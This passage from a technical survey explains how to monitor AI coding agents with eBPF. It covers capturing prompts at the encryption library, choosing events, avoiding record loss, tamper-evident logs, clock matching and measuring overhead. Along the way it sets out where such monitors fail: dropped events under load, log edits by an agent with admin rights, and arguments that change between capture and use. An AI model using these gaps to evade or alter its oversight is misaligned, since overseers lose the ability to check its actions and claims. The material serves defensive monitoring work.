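These results probably overstate what an observer could learn in practice. The classifier only had to choose from a list of answers it had trained on, but a real agent may do something that is not on the list. The researchers also hosted the models themselves, whereas many users share the servers and network of a commercial service.

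*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) also found recognisable patterns for different agent activities. It attributes them to the variety of an agent's output, which produces bursts of traffic of different sizes. Someone monitoring their own agent can use such patterns for a simple check, such as whether the harness was exchanging data with the model while a command ran. The patterns cannot replace the commands and file names in the kernel's record.

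### Reading text at the encryption library

An observer can read the text an agent sends on the agent's machine, before it is encrypted. Many programs use OpenSSL or a related library for encryption. To send text, a program passes it to the library's `SSL_write` function, and a uprobe at the start of that function can copy it. To receive text, the program calls `SSL_read` with an empty buffer for the library to fill, so the monitor records the buffer's location when the call begins and copies the text when the call returns. Bao et al. and Zheng et al. both use these functions to read an agent's prompts and the model's replies.

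The method needs no change to the harness, but it depends on how the harness encrypts its traffic. Some programs contain their own copy of the encryption library, and programs written in Go normally use Go's own encryption code, so the monitor has to attach to the right function in each case. Replies from a model tend to arrive in many small pieces, which the monitor has to join.

Long prompts can exceed the monitor's limit on each captured piece, which Bao and colleagues set at about 128 KB. The newest message is near the end of each request, so if the harness passes a long request to the library in one call, a monitor that keeps only the beginning would store the old messages repeatedly and lose the new one.

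GitLab measured about 1 microsecond per call for a uprobe that only counts calls, and 2.45 microseconds for one that times a function. It advises against probing functions that a thread calls more than 10,000 times a second. At that rate, counting alone uses 1% of a processor core. A model's reply that arrives in 100 pieces a second is far below this limit, and at 2.45 microseconds each, the probes would use about 0.025% of a core, plus the time needed to copy the text. But the same library may also handle large downloads. A program receiving 100 MB a second in 16 KB pieces would call `SSL_read` about 6,100 times a second, and the probes would use about 1.5% of a core. Attaching them only to the harness's process avoids this.

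The loss of privacy is a bigger problem than the slowdown. Prompts and replies can contain source code, customer data and anything else the agent has read. Each request to a commercial model normally also includes the user's API key, a secret code that lets its holder use the account. A monitor that stores the complete text therefore stores working keys, which anyone who can read the log can use. If the probes cover every program on a developer's laptop, they may also record private messages unrelated to the agent. Command lines pose a similar risk because people sometimes type passwords into them.

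Canale and Soulis designed their detector to record that an API key is present but never its value, and to keep only the server name from a configured web address. Wong and Chen warn that storing content makes the whole record sensitive, even if the record never leaves the machine. Their adapters for agent frameworks keep only metadata by default.

A reasonable policy is to leave text capture off unless the observer needs it to answer a specific question. When it is on, the monitor should remove keys and passwords before writing anything to disk. It should also store the text separately from the event record, let fewer people read it, and delete it early. The people whose work passes through the agent should know about the recording.

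### A minimal event list for a coding agent

Recording the items in the following list is enough to reconstruct most of what a coding agent's programs did. Every record should also contain the time, the process's number and start time, the user and the cgroup number.

| Event | How much to record | Additional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Process creation | Every event | Parent's number and start time |
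| Program start | Every event | Program path, arguments without secrets, working directory |
| Process exit | Every event | Exit status |
| Container start | Every event | Container identifier, command that requested it |
| File opening | Openings for writing, and all openings in protected directories | Path as given, full path, device and inode numbers, type of access, result |
| Reads and writes | One summary per process and file | Bytes read and written, times of the first and last of each |
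| Rename and delete | Every event | Old and new paths, device and inode numbers, result |
| Name lookup | Every event | Name, addresses returned |
| Connection attempt | Every event, including those within the machine | Addresses, ports, result |
| Connection close | Every event | Duration, bytes sent and received |
| Prompts and replies | Off by default | Text without keys or passwords |

The summaries of reads and writes record the times of both the first and last access because a process may read a file before the agent changes it and again afterwards. An observer who had only the first time could not tell that the process had a chance to read the agent's version.

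If the list still produces too many records, the summaries for build directories are the best place to reduce the volume, because compilers create and read thousands of temporary files there. Records of process creations, program starts and exits should be dropped last, because they are needed to connect other events to the agent.

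## Storing the record without losing events or slowing the system

To avoid losing process events when the volume gets too high, a monitoring system must control what happens to them between the kernel and the disk. Coding agents may cause almost no events while they wait for the model, then hundreds of thousands a second during a build.

### From the kernel buffer to a second machine

An eBPF program puts each record in a ring buffer, and the monitor's reader moves it to a file. The kernel normally holds the data in memory for several seconds before writing it to disk. A sender then copies the record to a second machine.

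Records can disappear at every stage. When the buffer is full, the kernel drops new records. If the program reading the buffer crashes, it loses any records it has taken but not yet written, and a power failure destroys those still in memory. If the network fails, the sender has to queue records on the disk, which may fill up. Until the records reach a second machine, an administrator of the first can also alter or delete them. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes a monitor whose records the company sends off the machine immediately.

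### How quickly a buffer fills

A build that produces 400,000 records a second, each 200 bytes long, generates 80 MB a second. At that rate, a 64 MB buffer overflows if the reader stalls for 0.8 seconds, perhaps because the disk is busy. The small eBPF program shown earlier has 276-byte records and a one-megabyte buffer, so at the same number of records a second, a stall of under 10 milliseconds would overflow it.

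A reader that never stalls can still be too slow. If *r* records arrive each second, the reader handles *c* of them, and each takes up *s* bytes, a buffer of *B* bytes fills after

t = B / ((r − c) × s)

A reader that handles 390,000 records a second falls behind by 2 MB a second, so a 64 MB buffer fills in 32 seconds. The monitor then loses 2.5% of the records for as long as the build continues at that rate. A larger buffer would only delay the loss. Reducing the data helps more, as the table shows for the same buffer size.

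| Change | Data per second | Stall before overflow | Data per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 MB | 0.8 s | 288 GB |
| A kernel filter keeps one record in four | 20 MB | 3.2 s | 72 GB |
| Records shrink to 17 bytes | 6.8 MB | 9.4 s | 24 GB |
| Both | 1.7 MB | 38 s | 6 GB |

The original 80 MB a second would also take up almost two-thirds of a one-gigabit network link to the second machine.

### Dropping records or making the process wait

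When the buffer is full, the monitor can drop new records, which keeps the agent's timing nearly unchanged but leaves gaps. Alternatively, it can make the monitored process wait for space, which keeps the record complete but slows the process. Most eBPF monitors drop records because an eBPF program generally cannot put a process to sleep until the reader catches up.

Linux's built-in audit system can lose events or slow the system. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit* (2024), found that `auditd` lost no events but slowed one benchmark about fivefold and another eightfold. Jiang, Huang and colleagues, in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), found that it dropped nearly all events under a heavy load. The settings may explain the difference, since the kernel can make a process wait a limited time for room in the audit queue and then drop the record. Jiang and colleagues also generated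 events on every processor core at once, while the *eAudit* test used a single thread.

Dropping records is better for measuring performance, for servers with paying users, and for training clusters where one slow machine delays the rest. Waiting suits an investigation in which one missing event could change the conclusion, but it can make a command time out and so change what the agent does next, and a crashed reader could freeze the agent. In a repeatable safety test, a good alternative is to drop records, count the losses, and repeat any run that lost an important type of event.

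A monitor that drops records must count every drop so that a reader of the log can tell a quiet period from an overloaded one. If a model writes that all tests pass but the log has no record of a test run, the missing record is evidence against the claim only if the drop count for that period is zero.

The earlier eBPF program should add one to a counter each time it drops a record because the buffer is full. Each record should also carry its processor core's number and a sequence number for that core, assigned before the program tries to store the record. A jump from 5,000 to 5,041 on one core then shows that 40 records are missing and roughly when they occurred. The program that reads the buffer should log the drop counts every second, even when they are zero, so that people can tell a monitor that has stopped reporting from an idle machine.

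### How eAudit avoids losing events

Sekar and colleagues tested existing tools on two simple benchmarks, one imitating a mail server and one repeatedly running `echo`. On the mail benchmark, CamFlow lost about 66% of the events the researchers counted and ProvBPF lost about 98%. To find out whether speed was the cause, the researchers inserted pauses into the benchmarks. Sysdig recorded everything once the benchmarks ran about three times slower, while CamFlow did so only when they ran 8 to 16 times slower. CamFlow began dropping records when its reader was using all of one processor core.

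Their own tool, eAudit, makes each record much shorter. It stores the event type in one byte and uses as few bytes as possible for each number. It keeps only the last three bytes of each timestamp and writes a separate time record whenever the leading bytes change, about every 17 milliseconds. The average record on the mail benchmark is 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for `auditd`. When the researchers padded eAudit's records by up to 160 bytes, its overhead rose by less than half with one or two busy cores, but it rose elevenfold with twelve busy cores.

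eAudit also uses two levels of buffer. Each core first collects records in a small buffer of its own, which needs no coordination with other cores. When that buffer holds *p* records, eAudit moves them to the shared ring buffer as one message, and it wakes the reader after every *w* messages. If adding a message takes time *t_q* and waking the reader takes *t_s*, the buffering time per event is

t_q/p + t_s/(w × p)

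On a 12-core machine, the time per message (*t_q*) was about 0.8 microseconds and the time per wake-up (*t_s*) was about 2.9 microseconds. Sending each event in its own message, with its own wake-up, would therefore take about 3.7 microseconds per event. eAudit's defaults of 100 records per message and 8 messages per wake-up reduce this to about 0.01 microseconds.

Larger batches also leave more records in memory, where a crash or an intruder could destroy them. With *N* cores, up to (N + w) × p records may be waiting, or 2,000 on this machine. Sekar and colleagues chose *w* by minimising the product of the buffering time and the number of waiting records, which gives

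w = √(N × t_s/t_q)

This is about 7 for twelve cores, and any value from 5 to 10 worked almost equally well. eAudit also lets users give each type of system call a weight. By default, a program start or a change of user rights goes to the reader immediately, while reads and writes can wait for the batch to fill. No record stays in a core's buffer for more than about 17 milliseconds.

eAudit lost no events on any of seven benchmarks, even when one of them made about 17 million system calls a second. Sysdig lost over 95% in the worst case. The processor time that eAudit used averaged 3.1% of the benchmarks' own, but the benchmarks took 18% longer on average. Without the three that make system calls as fast as possible, the average was 5.8%. For an agent's builds, the most relevant benchmark is probably the compilation of the Linux kernel, which makes relatively few system calls for the work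 it does.

Tracee and Tetragon, the maintained tools that seemed most practical for containers, both lost about 90% of the records on the mail benchmark. They also lost a significant share during the kernel compilation, where Sysdig lost almost none. Sekar and colleagues had configured Tracee and Tetragon to record most system calls, which the tools' developers may never have intended. These losses are a strong reason to configure both tools to record only a short list of events.

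The tests by Houssel and colleagues described earlier support the main finding, since eAudit lost no events in them either. However, Sekar and colleagues warn that machines with many more than a dozen cores might need several ring buffers or several readers.

### When one busy process crowds out the rest

Most monitors have one reader for the whole machine, so a process that causes a flood of events can use up the reader's time and push out the records of every other process. A coding agent could do this by accident while compiling a large project, which may leave gaps in the record of another agent on the same server.

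Jiang and colleagues tested this with two web applications on a 16-core server. While simulated visitors kept one application busy, the researchers connected to the other and checked whether the monitor had recorded the connection. Sysdig, LTTng and `auditd` each missed it in at least 107 of 120 attempts. Putting the applications in separate control groups with their own processor limits hardly helped, because the limits did not apply to the work the monitor's reader did for each application.

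Bigger buffers did not solve the problem either. On a 32-core machine, with the largest buffers the machines could support (768 MB per core), Sysdig still dropped about 88% of events and LTTng about 52%. Making processes wait protected the record but also slowed applications that were not causing the load. When the researchers modified Sysdig to work this way, the quiet application lost up to 83.7% of its performance because the application running alongside it was busy.

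Their own monitor, NoDrop, gives each thread a separate buffer. When the buffer fills, the thread stops its normal work to store its records, so a busy process slows mainly itself. NoDrop lost no events in these tests. Applications ran 6.58% slower on average than without a monitor, although the mail benchmark slowed by 14% to 34%.

The drawback of NoDrop for monitoring an AI agent is that it places its storage code in the memory of the monitored process, behind hardware protection, so the monitor is no longer fully outside the agent's programs. A simpler arrangement is to give each agent its own virtual machine and monitor. Where agents must share a kernel, records of process starts and connections should have a separate buffer, which the program reading the buffers always empties first. Records of reads and writes can then overflow without displacing the records of starts and connections.

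### Giving the reader its own resources

The reader competes with the agent for processor time, memory and disk access, and needs them most when the agent is busiest. Reserving a core for the reader and keeping the agent's processes off it prevents a build from delaying the reader. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a 32-core virtual machine, Sysdig slowed the single-threaded mail benchmark less than NoDrop did (8.6% against 19.1%) because Sysdig's reader had a spare core. One core may not be enough for the reader to keep up with a build that uses all the others.

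The reader also needs reserved memory, or the kernel may kill it when a build uses too much memory. Its files should be on a different disk from the one compilers write to, since they write heavily. File-system settings can also matter. Sekar and colleagues found that existing tools lost far more data on recent versions of Fedora, which compress files by default and so write them more slowly. The monitor should also ignore its own activity, because otherwise each record it writes creates another write event to record.

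Removing repeated records can save work, but only if the method is fast. Jiang and colleagues tried an algorithm that removed over 70% of events but handled only 2,000 a second per core. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) used a simpler check inside the kernel that drops a record if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second. This reduced their monitor's overhead by 34% on average. The log no longer shows how often a call occurred, so the monitor should count the repeats.

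### Matching clocks on different machines

Records from two machines may appear in the wrong order because their clocks differ. If the harness runs on one machine and the commands on another, a command can seem to start before the harness requested it. An uncorrected clock that gains 20 microseconds a second is 1.7 seconds fast after a day.

The monitor can estimate the difference by sending a message and receiving a reply. Suppose the first machine sends the message at *t₁* and receives the reply at *t₄*, by its own clock. The second receives the message at *t₂* and replies at *t₃*, by its clock. The second clock is ahead by about

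((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

If the four times are 0, 45, 47 and 12 milliseconds, the estimate is 40 milliseconds. The messages were in transit for 10 milliseconds in total, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 5 milliseconds. Two events less than 5 milliseconds apart after correction could have happened in either order.

Each record should use a clock that counts steadily from when the machine started, because the ordinary date and time can jump when the system corrects them. Comparing clocks every minute and storing the results lets an analyst correct the times later. Even on a single machine, batches from different cores can arrive out of order, so the analyst has to sort them by time.

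### Protecting stored records from changes

An agent or intruder with administrator rights could edit the log. A cryptographic tag, a short code computed from a record and a secret key, makes such edits detectable. But an agent or intruder who finds the key could compute new tags for the altered log.

Nitro, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built, avoids this by changing the key after every record and erasing the old one. It computes each tag from the current key, the new record and the previous tag. Someone who takes control later finds only the current key, so they cannot recompute earlier tags. An auditor who kept the first key on another machine can repeat the whole calculation and compare the result. Nitro also encrypts the tags it stores, so that nobody can delete the latest records and present an older tag as the final one.

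Signing records takes processor time when the logger has the least to spare. Adding it to eAudit multiplied the overhead by about 5.8 and the data loss by about 35. The increase in data loss suggests that eAudit was losing some events even without signing in these tests, which ran on a 36-core virtual machine. Nitro gives each core its own key and signs records inside the kernel. It lost almost no data under loads that made other systems lose 31% to 98%.

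Tags can be used to detect changes to the log, but not to restore deleted records. Nitro's recommended settings move records out of each core's buffer every 0.2 seconds and on to the reader every second, so a crash could erase more than a second of activity. If the monitor signs a record and then drops it, the auditor's check would fail, much as it would after tampering. When monitoring an agent, it is more useful to send records quickly to a machine the agent cannot control, because the contents survive. Tags are a good addition if the people running that machine might also have a reason to change the log.

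Neither method helps with events that never entered the log. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) concluded that recent tamper-resistant systems were too slow to create entries for the vast majority of attack events. A stored record can also be wrong from the start, in which case a tag would protect the wrong value. By Houssel and colleagues' count, 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument from the program's own memory, where it can change between the monitor's read and the kernel's.

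### Testing the whole path

Running `echo` 50,000 times tests the monitor at only one speed. A fuller test raises the rate until records go missing:

1. In the agent's container, run a small program that opens a specially named file a known number of times, at 1,000 openings a second.
2. Repeat at 10,000, 100,000 and 400,000 a second, for five minutes each, using several cores for the higher rates. Set the monitor to record every opening of that file.
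3. During each run, start 100 short processes at regular intervals, to check whether the flood crowds out rare events.
4. Count the stored records on the second machine and read the monitor's drop counter.

The loss at each rate is

loss = (1 − stored/generated) × 100%

Stored records plus counted drops should equal the number of records generated. If they don't, the monitor is losing records somewhere it does not count them, perhaps in the reader or on the network. If the program takes longer than planned, the monitor may be making it wait.

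Test runs must be long enough to fill the buffer, because a reader that is too slow loses no records until then. With the 64 MB buffer and the reader that handles 390,000 records a second, a 20-second run at 400,000 a second would show no loss, but a five-minute run would generate 120 million records and lose about 2.7 million. The highest rate without loss should be well above the busiest rate in the agent's real sessions, and the test needs repeating after any change to the kernel, the event list or the disk.

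## Measuring how much the monitor changes timing

A monitor that stores every event can still slow the programs it records. The basic test is to time the same work with and without the monitor. Watson (2022) did this in *The Probe Effect*, a University of Cambridge lecture, using `dd`, a command that copies data. In each run, `dd` copied ten megabytes of zeros and threw them away, while DTrace, a tracing system similar in purpose to eBPF, recorded one kind of kernel activity. Watson chose this workload because it would show high overhead.

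The table gives the mean of 11 runs per condition. The last column is the extra time divided by the number of times the kernel acquired or released a lock, which was roughly 170,000.

| What DTrace did | Mean time | Added time | Per lock operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.208 s | | |
| Counted memory allocations | 0.213 s | No detectable effect | |
| Counted lock operations | 0.435 s | 109% | 1.3 µs |
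| Counted them only for `dd` | 0.558 s | 168% | 2.1 µs |
| Recorded the call stack at each lock operation | 1.462 s | 602% | 7.4 µs |
| Recorded it only for `dd` | 1.513 s | 627% | 7.7 µs |

Counting memory allocations had no detectable effect because there were only six. At 1.3 microseconds each, counting them would have added about 8 microseconds, too little to show on a timer that displayed only hundredths of a second.

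Restricting the count to `dd` made the slowdown worse, probably because the probe has to fire before DTrace can check which program triggered it. The check added about 0.7 microseconds to every lock operation. Most of the operations that delayed `dd` were its own, so they passed the filter and DTrace still counted them. Filtering saved work in the container tests by Houssel and colleagues because half of the events there were unwanted.

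### Small probes with large side effects

Multiplying the number of events by the time per event and subtracting the result from the measured time can give the wrong answer, as Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues showed in *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis* (2008). They ran nine standard benchmark programs on a Pentium 4 computer and collected between one and 14 hardware counters, which are the processor's own tallies of events such as cache misses. Reading the counters takes very few instructions, but the speed of a video encoder, `h264ref`, varied by up to a fifth depending on how many they collected.

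Program speed did not change steadily with the number of counters. One program ran 7% faster with two counters than with one. Adding software counters to a Perl interpreter increased its instructions by less than 1.8%, but its speed changed by anything from a 15% gain to an 8% loss.

They also point out that nobody can observe an undisturbed run, since even counting the processor's cycles requires a counter, so they compared runs with different amounts of measurement. If two such runs take very different times, the measurement must have disturbed the program in at least one of them.

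Their main remedy is causal analysis, which means changing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same. They had passed the list of counters to each program through environment variables, which are text settings a program receives when it starts. A longer list moved the program's stack to a different place in memory. When they padded the settings to a constant length, the swings in `h264ref` disappeared, so the counters themselves had not caused the swings.

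Their other remedy, variant generation, repeats the comparison under many memory layouts and averages the results. One test used 484 combinations of environment size and the order in which the linker joined the program's parts. This averages out conditions that happen to favour one side of the comparison, but it can't remove a disturbance caused by the measurement itself.

For an agent, the monitored and unmonitored runs should start from the same directory with the same environment variables. Mytkowicz and colleagues turned off the kernel's random placement of the stack to make their runs repeatable. Leaving randomization on and doing more runs is safer, because any effect of the layout becomes random variation. Testing several levels of monitoring also helps, such as no probes, empty probes, counting only and full recording. If the time jumps at one level and falls at the next, something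 other than the amount of recording is probably responsible.

The lack of an undisturbed run matters less when measuring an agent's total running time, because a clock on another machine can record the start and end of a session with almost no disturbance. This method doesn't record what happens in between.

Low overhead doesn't ensure accurate measurements. *Don't Trust Your Profiler* (Burchell, Larose and colleagues, 2023) found that Java profilers slowed programs by an average of only 1% to 5.4% but disagreed with one another. One difficulty in measuring Java programs is that probes in their code can interfere with the compiler's optimisations. In *Instrumentation-based Profiling on JVMs is Broken*, Marr (2024) reduces this interference by adding the probes late in compilation. A monitor that attaches only to the kernel avoids this particular problem.

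### Why uneven delays matter

Orton (2022) argues in *Dynamic analysis for concurrency optimisation*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, that a figure such as "the monitor adds 5%" is misleading because it sounds as if the whole computer had become 5% slower. A monitor delays a program only when it records an event, and events are more common in some parts of a program than in others.

Orton tested how tracing delays affect a commercial Java server with about 500,000 lines of code. The tracer added an adjustable delay to each event it recorded, and Orton ran each configuration 20 times. In the standard setup, most events came from a phase in which the server did little work in parallel. Longer delays stretched that phase, so fewer threads were busy on average. When Orton put the delays in database functions that background threads used, the average number of busy threads rose.

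Some configurations that made the tracer hold extra memory instead of doing extra computation changed thread use substantially but hardly changed the total running time. The maximum number of threads in use also changed, with no steady trend as the overhead increased. Orton studied one server under one simulated workload, so the sizes of these effects may not apply elsewhere, but the reason for them applies to any monitor that responds to events.

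Suppose an agent starts two commands at once. One opens 100,000 files and takes 10 seconds, and the other mostly computes and takes 10.05 seconds. If the monitor adds 1 microsecond to each file opening, the first command takes 10.1 seconds and finishes last, although the pair takes only 0.5% longer. If both commands write to the same results file, its final contents may change. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency* warns that a changed order could even cause a deadlock in a program with a limited number of threads.

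An observer should therefore compare the order and overlap of commands as well as the total time. The harness's log is a good source for this because it exists both with and without the monitor.

### The results for two agent monitors

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without their monitor, AgentSight, making three runs per condition. With the monitor, the time rose from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds (3.4%) for getting to know a code repository, from 22.54 to 23.64 seconds (4.9%) for writing code, and from 92.40 to 92.72 seconds (0.4%) for compiling a repository. The paper's figure of less than 3% overhead is an average across the three tasks, two of which exceeded 3%.

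Compilation had the smallest slowdown, which is odd because it normally causes the most kernel events. At 1 microsecond per event, the extra 4.35 seconds in the repository task would require more than four million events in about two minutes. Even with the slower probes on the encryption library, which take about 2.5 microseconds per call, it would require almost two million calls. An agent reading a repository is unlikely to produce that many. AgentSight's own software may have competed with the agent for processor time, but most of the difference probably arose because the model happened to reply more slowly or take more steps. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right. The same variation could also have hidden a real slowdown during compilation.

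Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden without a model. Their workload repeated a cycle 1,000 times, each time creating a process, running a command, reading and writing a file, and renaming it. They ran 90 rounds of this workload on an x86-64 machine and 90 on an ARM64 machine. On the x86-64 machine, the workload took 1.57 seconds without monitoring. Agent-Warden slowed it by an average of 0.2% when it kept its marks in a map and 1.1% when it attached them to the kernel's own data. On the ARM64 machine, the workload took 8.30 seconds without monitoring and slowed by 3.5% with either method.

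The 0.2% slowdown had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points over the 90 rounds, so its standard error is 1.2/√90, or about 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.5%, so the test did not establish any slowdown in that case. On the ARM64 machine, the interval is about 3.4% to 3.6%. These calculations assume that the rounds were independent.

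A time per cycle is easier to apply to other work than a percentage. On the ARM64 machine, the slowdown was about 290 microseconds per cycle (3.5% of 8.30 seconds, divided by 1,000). If an agent did the equivalent of 5,000 cycles in an hour, the monitor would add about 1.5 seconds, or 0.04% of the hour. A large build could have a very different mix of events, so this is only a rough guide.

The percentage slowdown also depends on the framework that runs the agent. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that a typical Python tool call took about 30 milliseconds in MetaGPT and 333 in LangGraph. A monitor that added 1 millisecond to each call would slow it by 3.3% in MetaGPT and 0.3% in LangGraph. *AgentLens* also found that the amount of kernel work tool calls caused varied widely between frameworks, so the added time would probably differ too.

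### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the monitor adds *d* to the average running time, and running times have a standard deviation of *s* both with and without it. With *n* runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s√(2/n).

A common aim is 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To achieve this, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Solving for *n* gives

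n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

The table shows the number of runs needed in each condition.

| Variation between runs | To detect 1% | To detect 3% | To detect 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63 | Under 10 | Under 10 |
| 5% | 393 | 44 | Under 10 |
| 10% | 1,570 | 175 | 16 |
| 20% | 6,280 | 698 | 63 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. A live agent's running times probably vary by more than 10%, since it can solve the same task in five steps or in fifteen. Even at 10%, detecting a 3% slowdown would take 350 sessions in total. The AgentSight test, with three runs per condition, could reliably detect a 3.4% slowdown only if running times varied by no more than about 1.5%. The real limit is lower, because the formula underestimates the number of runs needed when there are so few.

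More runs do not help if conditions drift between them. *Runner vs OTel Overhead Findings* (2026), the test log of a small open-source project, compared an eBPF recorder with the same recorder plus application tracing. In separate batches of 20 runs, the recorder alone was 122 milliseconds slower at the median, although it was doing less. When the developers ran the two in adjacent pairs and alternated which went first, the recorder alone was 111 milliseconds faster. The running times varied too much to say how much the tracing added, but the reversal shows that comparing batches run at different times can give the wrong answer. A simple protection is to run alternating pairs and test the differences within them, which removes the effect of any slow drift that affects both runs.

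Short tests exaggerate overhead because one-time setup takes up a larger share of the run. In the same log, the test program took 0.88 seconds with application tracing alone and 1.74 seconds with the eBPF recorder added, an increase of 97.5%. Attaching the probes, which happens once per run, accounted for more than 0.4 seconds of that increase. The whole 0.86-second increase would be about 0.14% of a ten-minute session.

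The kernel can also measure part of the overhead directly, without comparing runs. When an administrator turns on a setting, Linux records how many times each eBPF program runs and the total time it takes. An example in Red Hat's *Measuring BPF performance* (2022) shows 160,512,637 runs that took 35.9 seconds in total, or about 224 nanoseconds each. A program that ran two million times at that speed during a ten-minute session would use 0.45 seconds, less than 0.1% of the session. The model's replies do not affect this number, so one session gives a useful estimate. The true overhead is higher, because the number leaves out the time to reach and leave the hook, the work of the program that reads the records, and any slowdown from sharing the processor's caches.

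Using extra probes to time the monitor's probes is less reliable. Red Hat explains that the kernel does not guarantee the order in which eBPF programs attached to the same hook run, so the timing program may start only after the monitor's program has finished.

### Replaying a recorded session

Most of the variation in a live session comes from the model, while most of the monitor's delay falls on the commands. Replaying stored model replies separates the two:

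1. Record one live session, including every model reply and the time before it arrived. Save a copy of the container as it was at the start.
2. Before each test run, restore that copy. Replace the connection to the model with a local program that returns the stored replies in order.
3. Keep local copies of any packages or web pages that the commands download.
4. Run the session with and without the monitor in alternating order.
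5. Compare each command's output and exit status with those in the original session.

Suppose a ten-minute session consists of eight minutes of waiting for the model and two minutes of running commands. The standard deviation is 60 seconds for the waiting time and 2 seconds for the command time. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(60² + 2²), or almost exactly 60 seconds. A monitor that slows the commands by 3% adds 3.6 seconds. Detecting that difference in live sessions would take about 4,400 runs per condition. With replay, only the 2-second variation remains, so six or seven runs would be enough.

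*ActPlane* (2026) replayed 68 recorded tool actions, in three trials per setting, to test a tool that enforces rules on agents through eBPF. With 32 rules loaded, the slowdown was 1.9% in the replay and 6.5% when compiling the Linux kernel. *ActPlane* attributes the lower result to the pauses while the model replies. However, it also says that a model reply takes 2 to 10 seconds, which is 100,000 to a million times longer than the delay the tool adds to a whole tool call. With pauses that long, the slowdown would be 0.001% or less. Either the replay had much shorter pauses, or most of the 1.9% was variation between trials.

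Replaying a recorded session without the pauses between commands takes less time and shows how much the monitor slows the commands. Replaying it with the original pauses gives a better estimate of how much longer a user would wait. The pauses also give the process that reads the monitor's events time to catch up, as they would in a live session.

Replay also works for the servers that run models. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a system that records agents' requests and replays them to a model server. Profiling the server increased the time per text-generation step by less than 0.1%. That result applies to the provider's server, not the machine where the agent's commands run.

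If the monitor delays a command past its time limit, a live model might try something else, but a replayed session continues with the next stored reply. A run in which the outputs differ should stay in the results with a note, because discarding it could remove a case in which the monitor mattered. Replaying twenty different sessions ten times each is better than replaying one session 200 times, since a single session may contain few of the commands that the monitor slows most.

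### Delays that averages hide

The average slowdown can be small even if the monitor delays a few commands badly. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands that take 200 milliseconds each. If the monitor delays four of them by half a second each, the total time rises by only 2 seconds, or 1%. But those four commands take three and a half times as long as usual, and one of them may exceed its time limit. Such delays can occur when a buffer fills and the monitor makes processes wait, or when the monitor's reader takes over a busy processor core.

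Engineers often describe these delays by the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of commands do not exceed. A test needs about 300 commands for a 95% chance of including even one from the slowest 1%, and preferably several thousand for a stable estimate. The *Runner vs OTel Overhead Findings* log gives a 99th percentile for sets of 20 runs, but with so few runs this is just the slowest one. In the paired test it was more than twice the median for both setups, and another set of 20 might have given a very different number.

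The harness's log can show how long each command took in both conditions. The analyst should compare commands of the same kind, because the 99th percentile of a mixture of two-millisecond file listings and two-minute builds depends mostly on how many builds there were. Commands in one session are not independent, since a busy disk can slow many of them together, so the analyst should treat each session, rather than each command, as one observation when calculating the uncertainty.

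### Showing that the slowdown is small enough

A test that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that the monitor is harmless, because it may have had too few runs to detect a difference. A careless test with large variation is more likely to get this result than a careful one.

In Watson's count of memory allocations, the average time rose by 0.0045 seconds, or 2.2%, and the statistical software reported "No difference proven at 95.0% confidence". The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.5% to +4.9%, so the timings are compatible with no slowdown or with one of nearly 5%.

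An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the observer chooses a margin, *m*, the largest change that would not matter. The test then has to reject two possibilities at the 5% level, that the monitor slows the work by *m* or more and that it speeds it up by *m* or more. An unexplained gain in speed matters too, because it would also mean that the monitor had changed the run. The usual way to carry out the test is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between −m and +m:

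difference ± t × s√(2/n)

The value of *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is 1.725 for two groups of 11 runs. Watson's two groups had a combined standard deviation of 0.00625 seconds, so the interval is 0.0045 ± 0.0046 seconds, or about 0% to 4.4% of the unmonitored time. The monitor passes with a margin of 5% but fails with a margin of 3%, even though an ordinary test found no significant difference.

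If the monitor has no effect, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 17.1 × (s/m)² runs per condition, where s is the variation between runs and m is the margin. A variation of 10% and a margin of 3% require about 190 runs. If the true slowdown is 1%, the number rises to about 310, because the slowdown is only two percentage points below the margin. The large number of runs is another reason to use replay.

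The margin, which is the largest slowdown counted as acceptable, should depend on how much delay the agent's work can tolerate. If the agent's longest test run takes 110 seconds and has a limit of 120, a slowdown of about 9% would reach the limit, so a margin of 5% leaves some room. Passing a margin chosen after seeing the results proves very little, because the observer can always pick one that the monitor passes.

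### What to report

A report on a monitor's overhead should include processor time as well as running time. A monitor can do a lot of extra work on idle processor cores without delaying anything, until a large build needs those cores. Heiser (2025), in *Performance*, calls it a "benchmarking crime" to equate a loss of throughput with overhead, and recommends reporting the processing time per unit of data. If that time rises from 2 to 4.4 microseconds per kilobyte, the overhead is 120%, even if throughput barely falls.

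For a coding agent, a useful report would contain the following:

- **Workload:** the tasks, whether the model was live, replayed or absent, and how much of the time the agent spent waiting for it.
- **Monitor settings:** the events, hooks and filters, with the number of events per second and the number lost.
- **Computer:** the processor, number of cores, kernel version and environment settings.
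- **Runs:** how many there were in each condition, their order, any warm-up runs, and every run left out, with the reason.
- **Running time:** the averages in seconds with and without the monitor, the standard deviations, and a confidence interval for the difference. The time to attach the probes should be separate.
- **Processor time:** the extra time used by the observed programs and by the monitor itself, per command or per build.
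- **Slow commands:** the median, 99th percentile and longest time for each common type of command, and how many commands reached their time limits.
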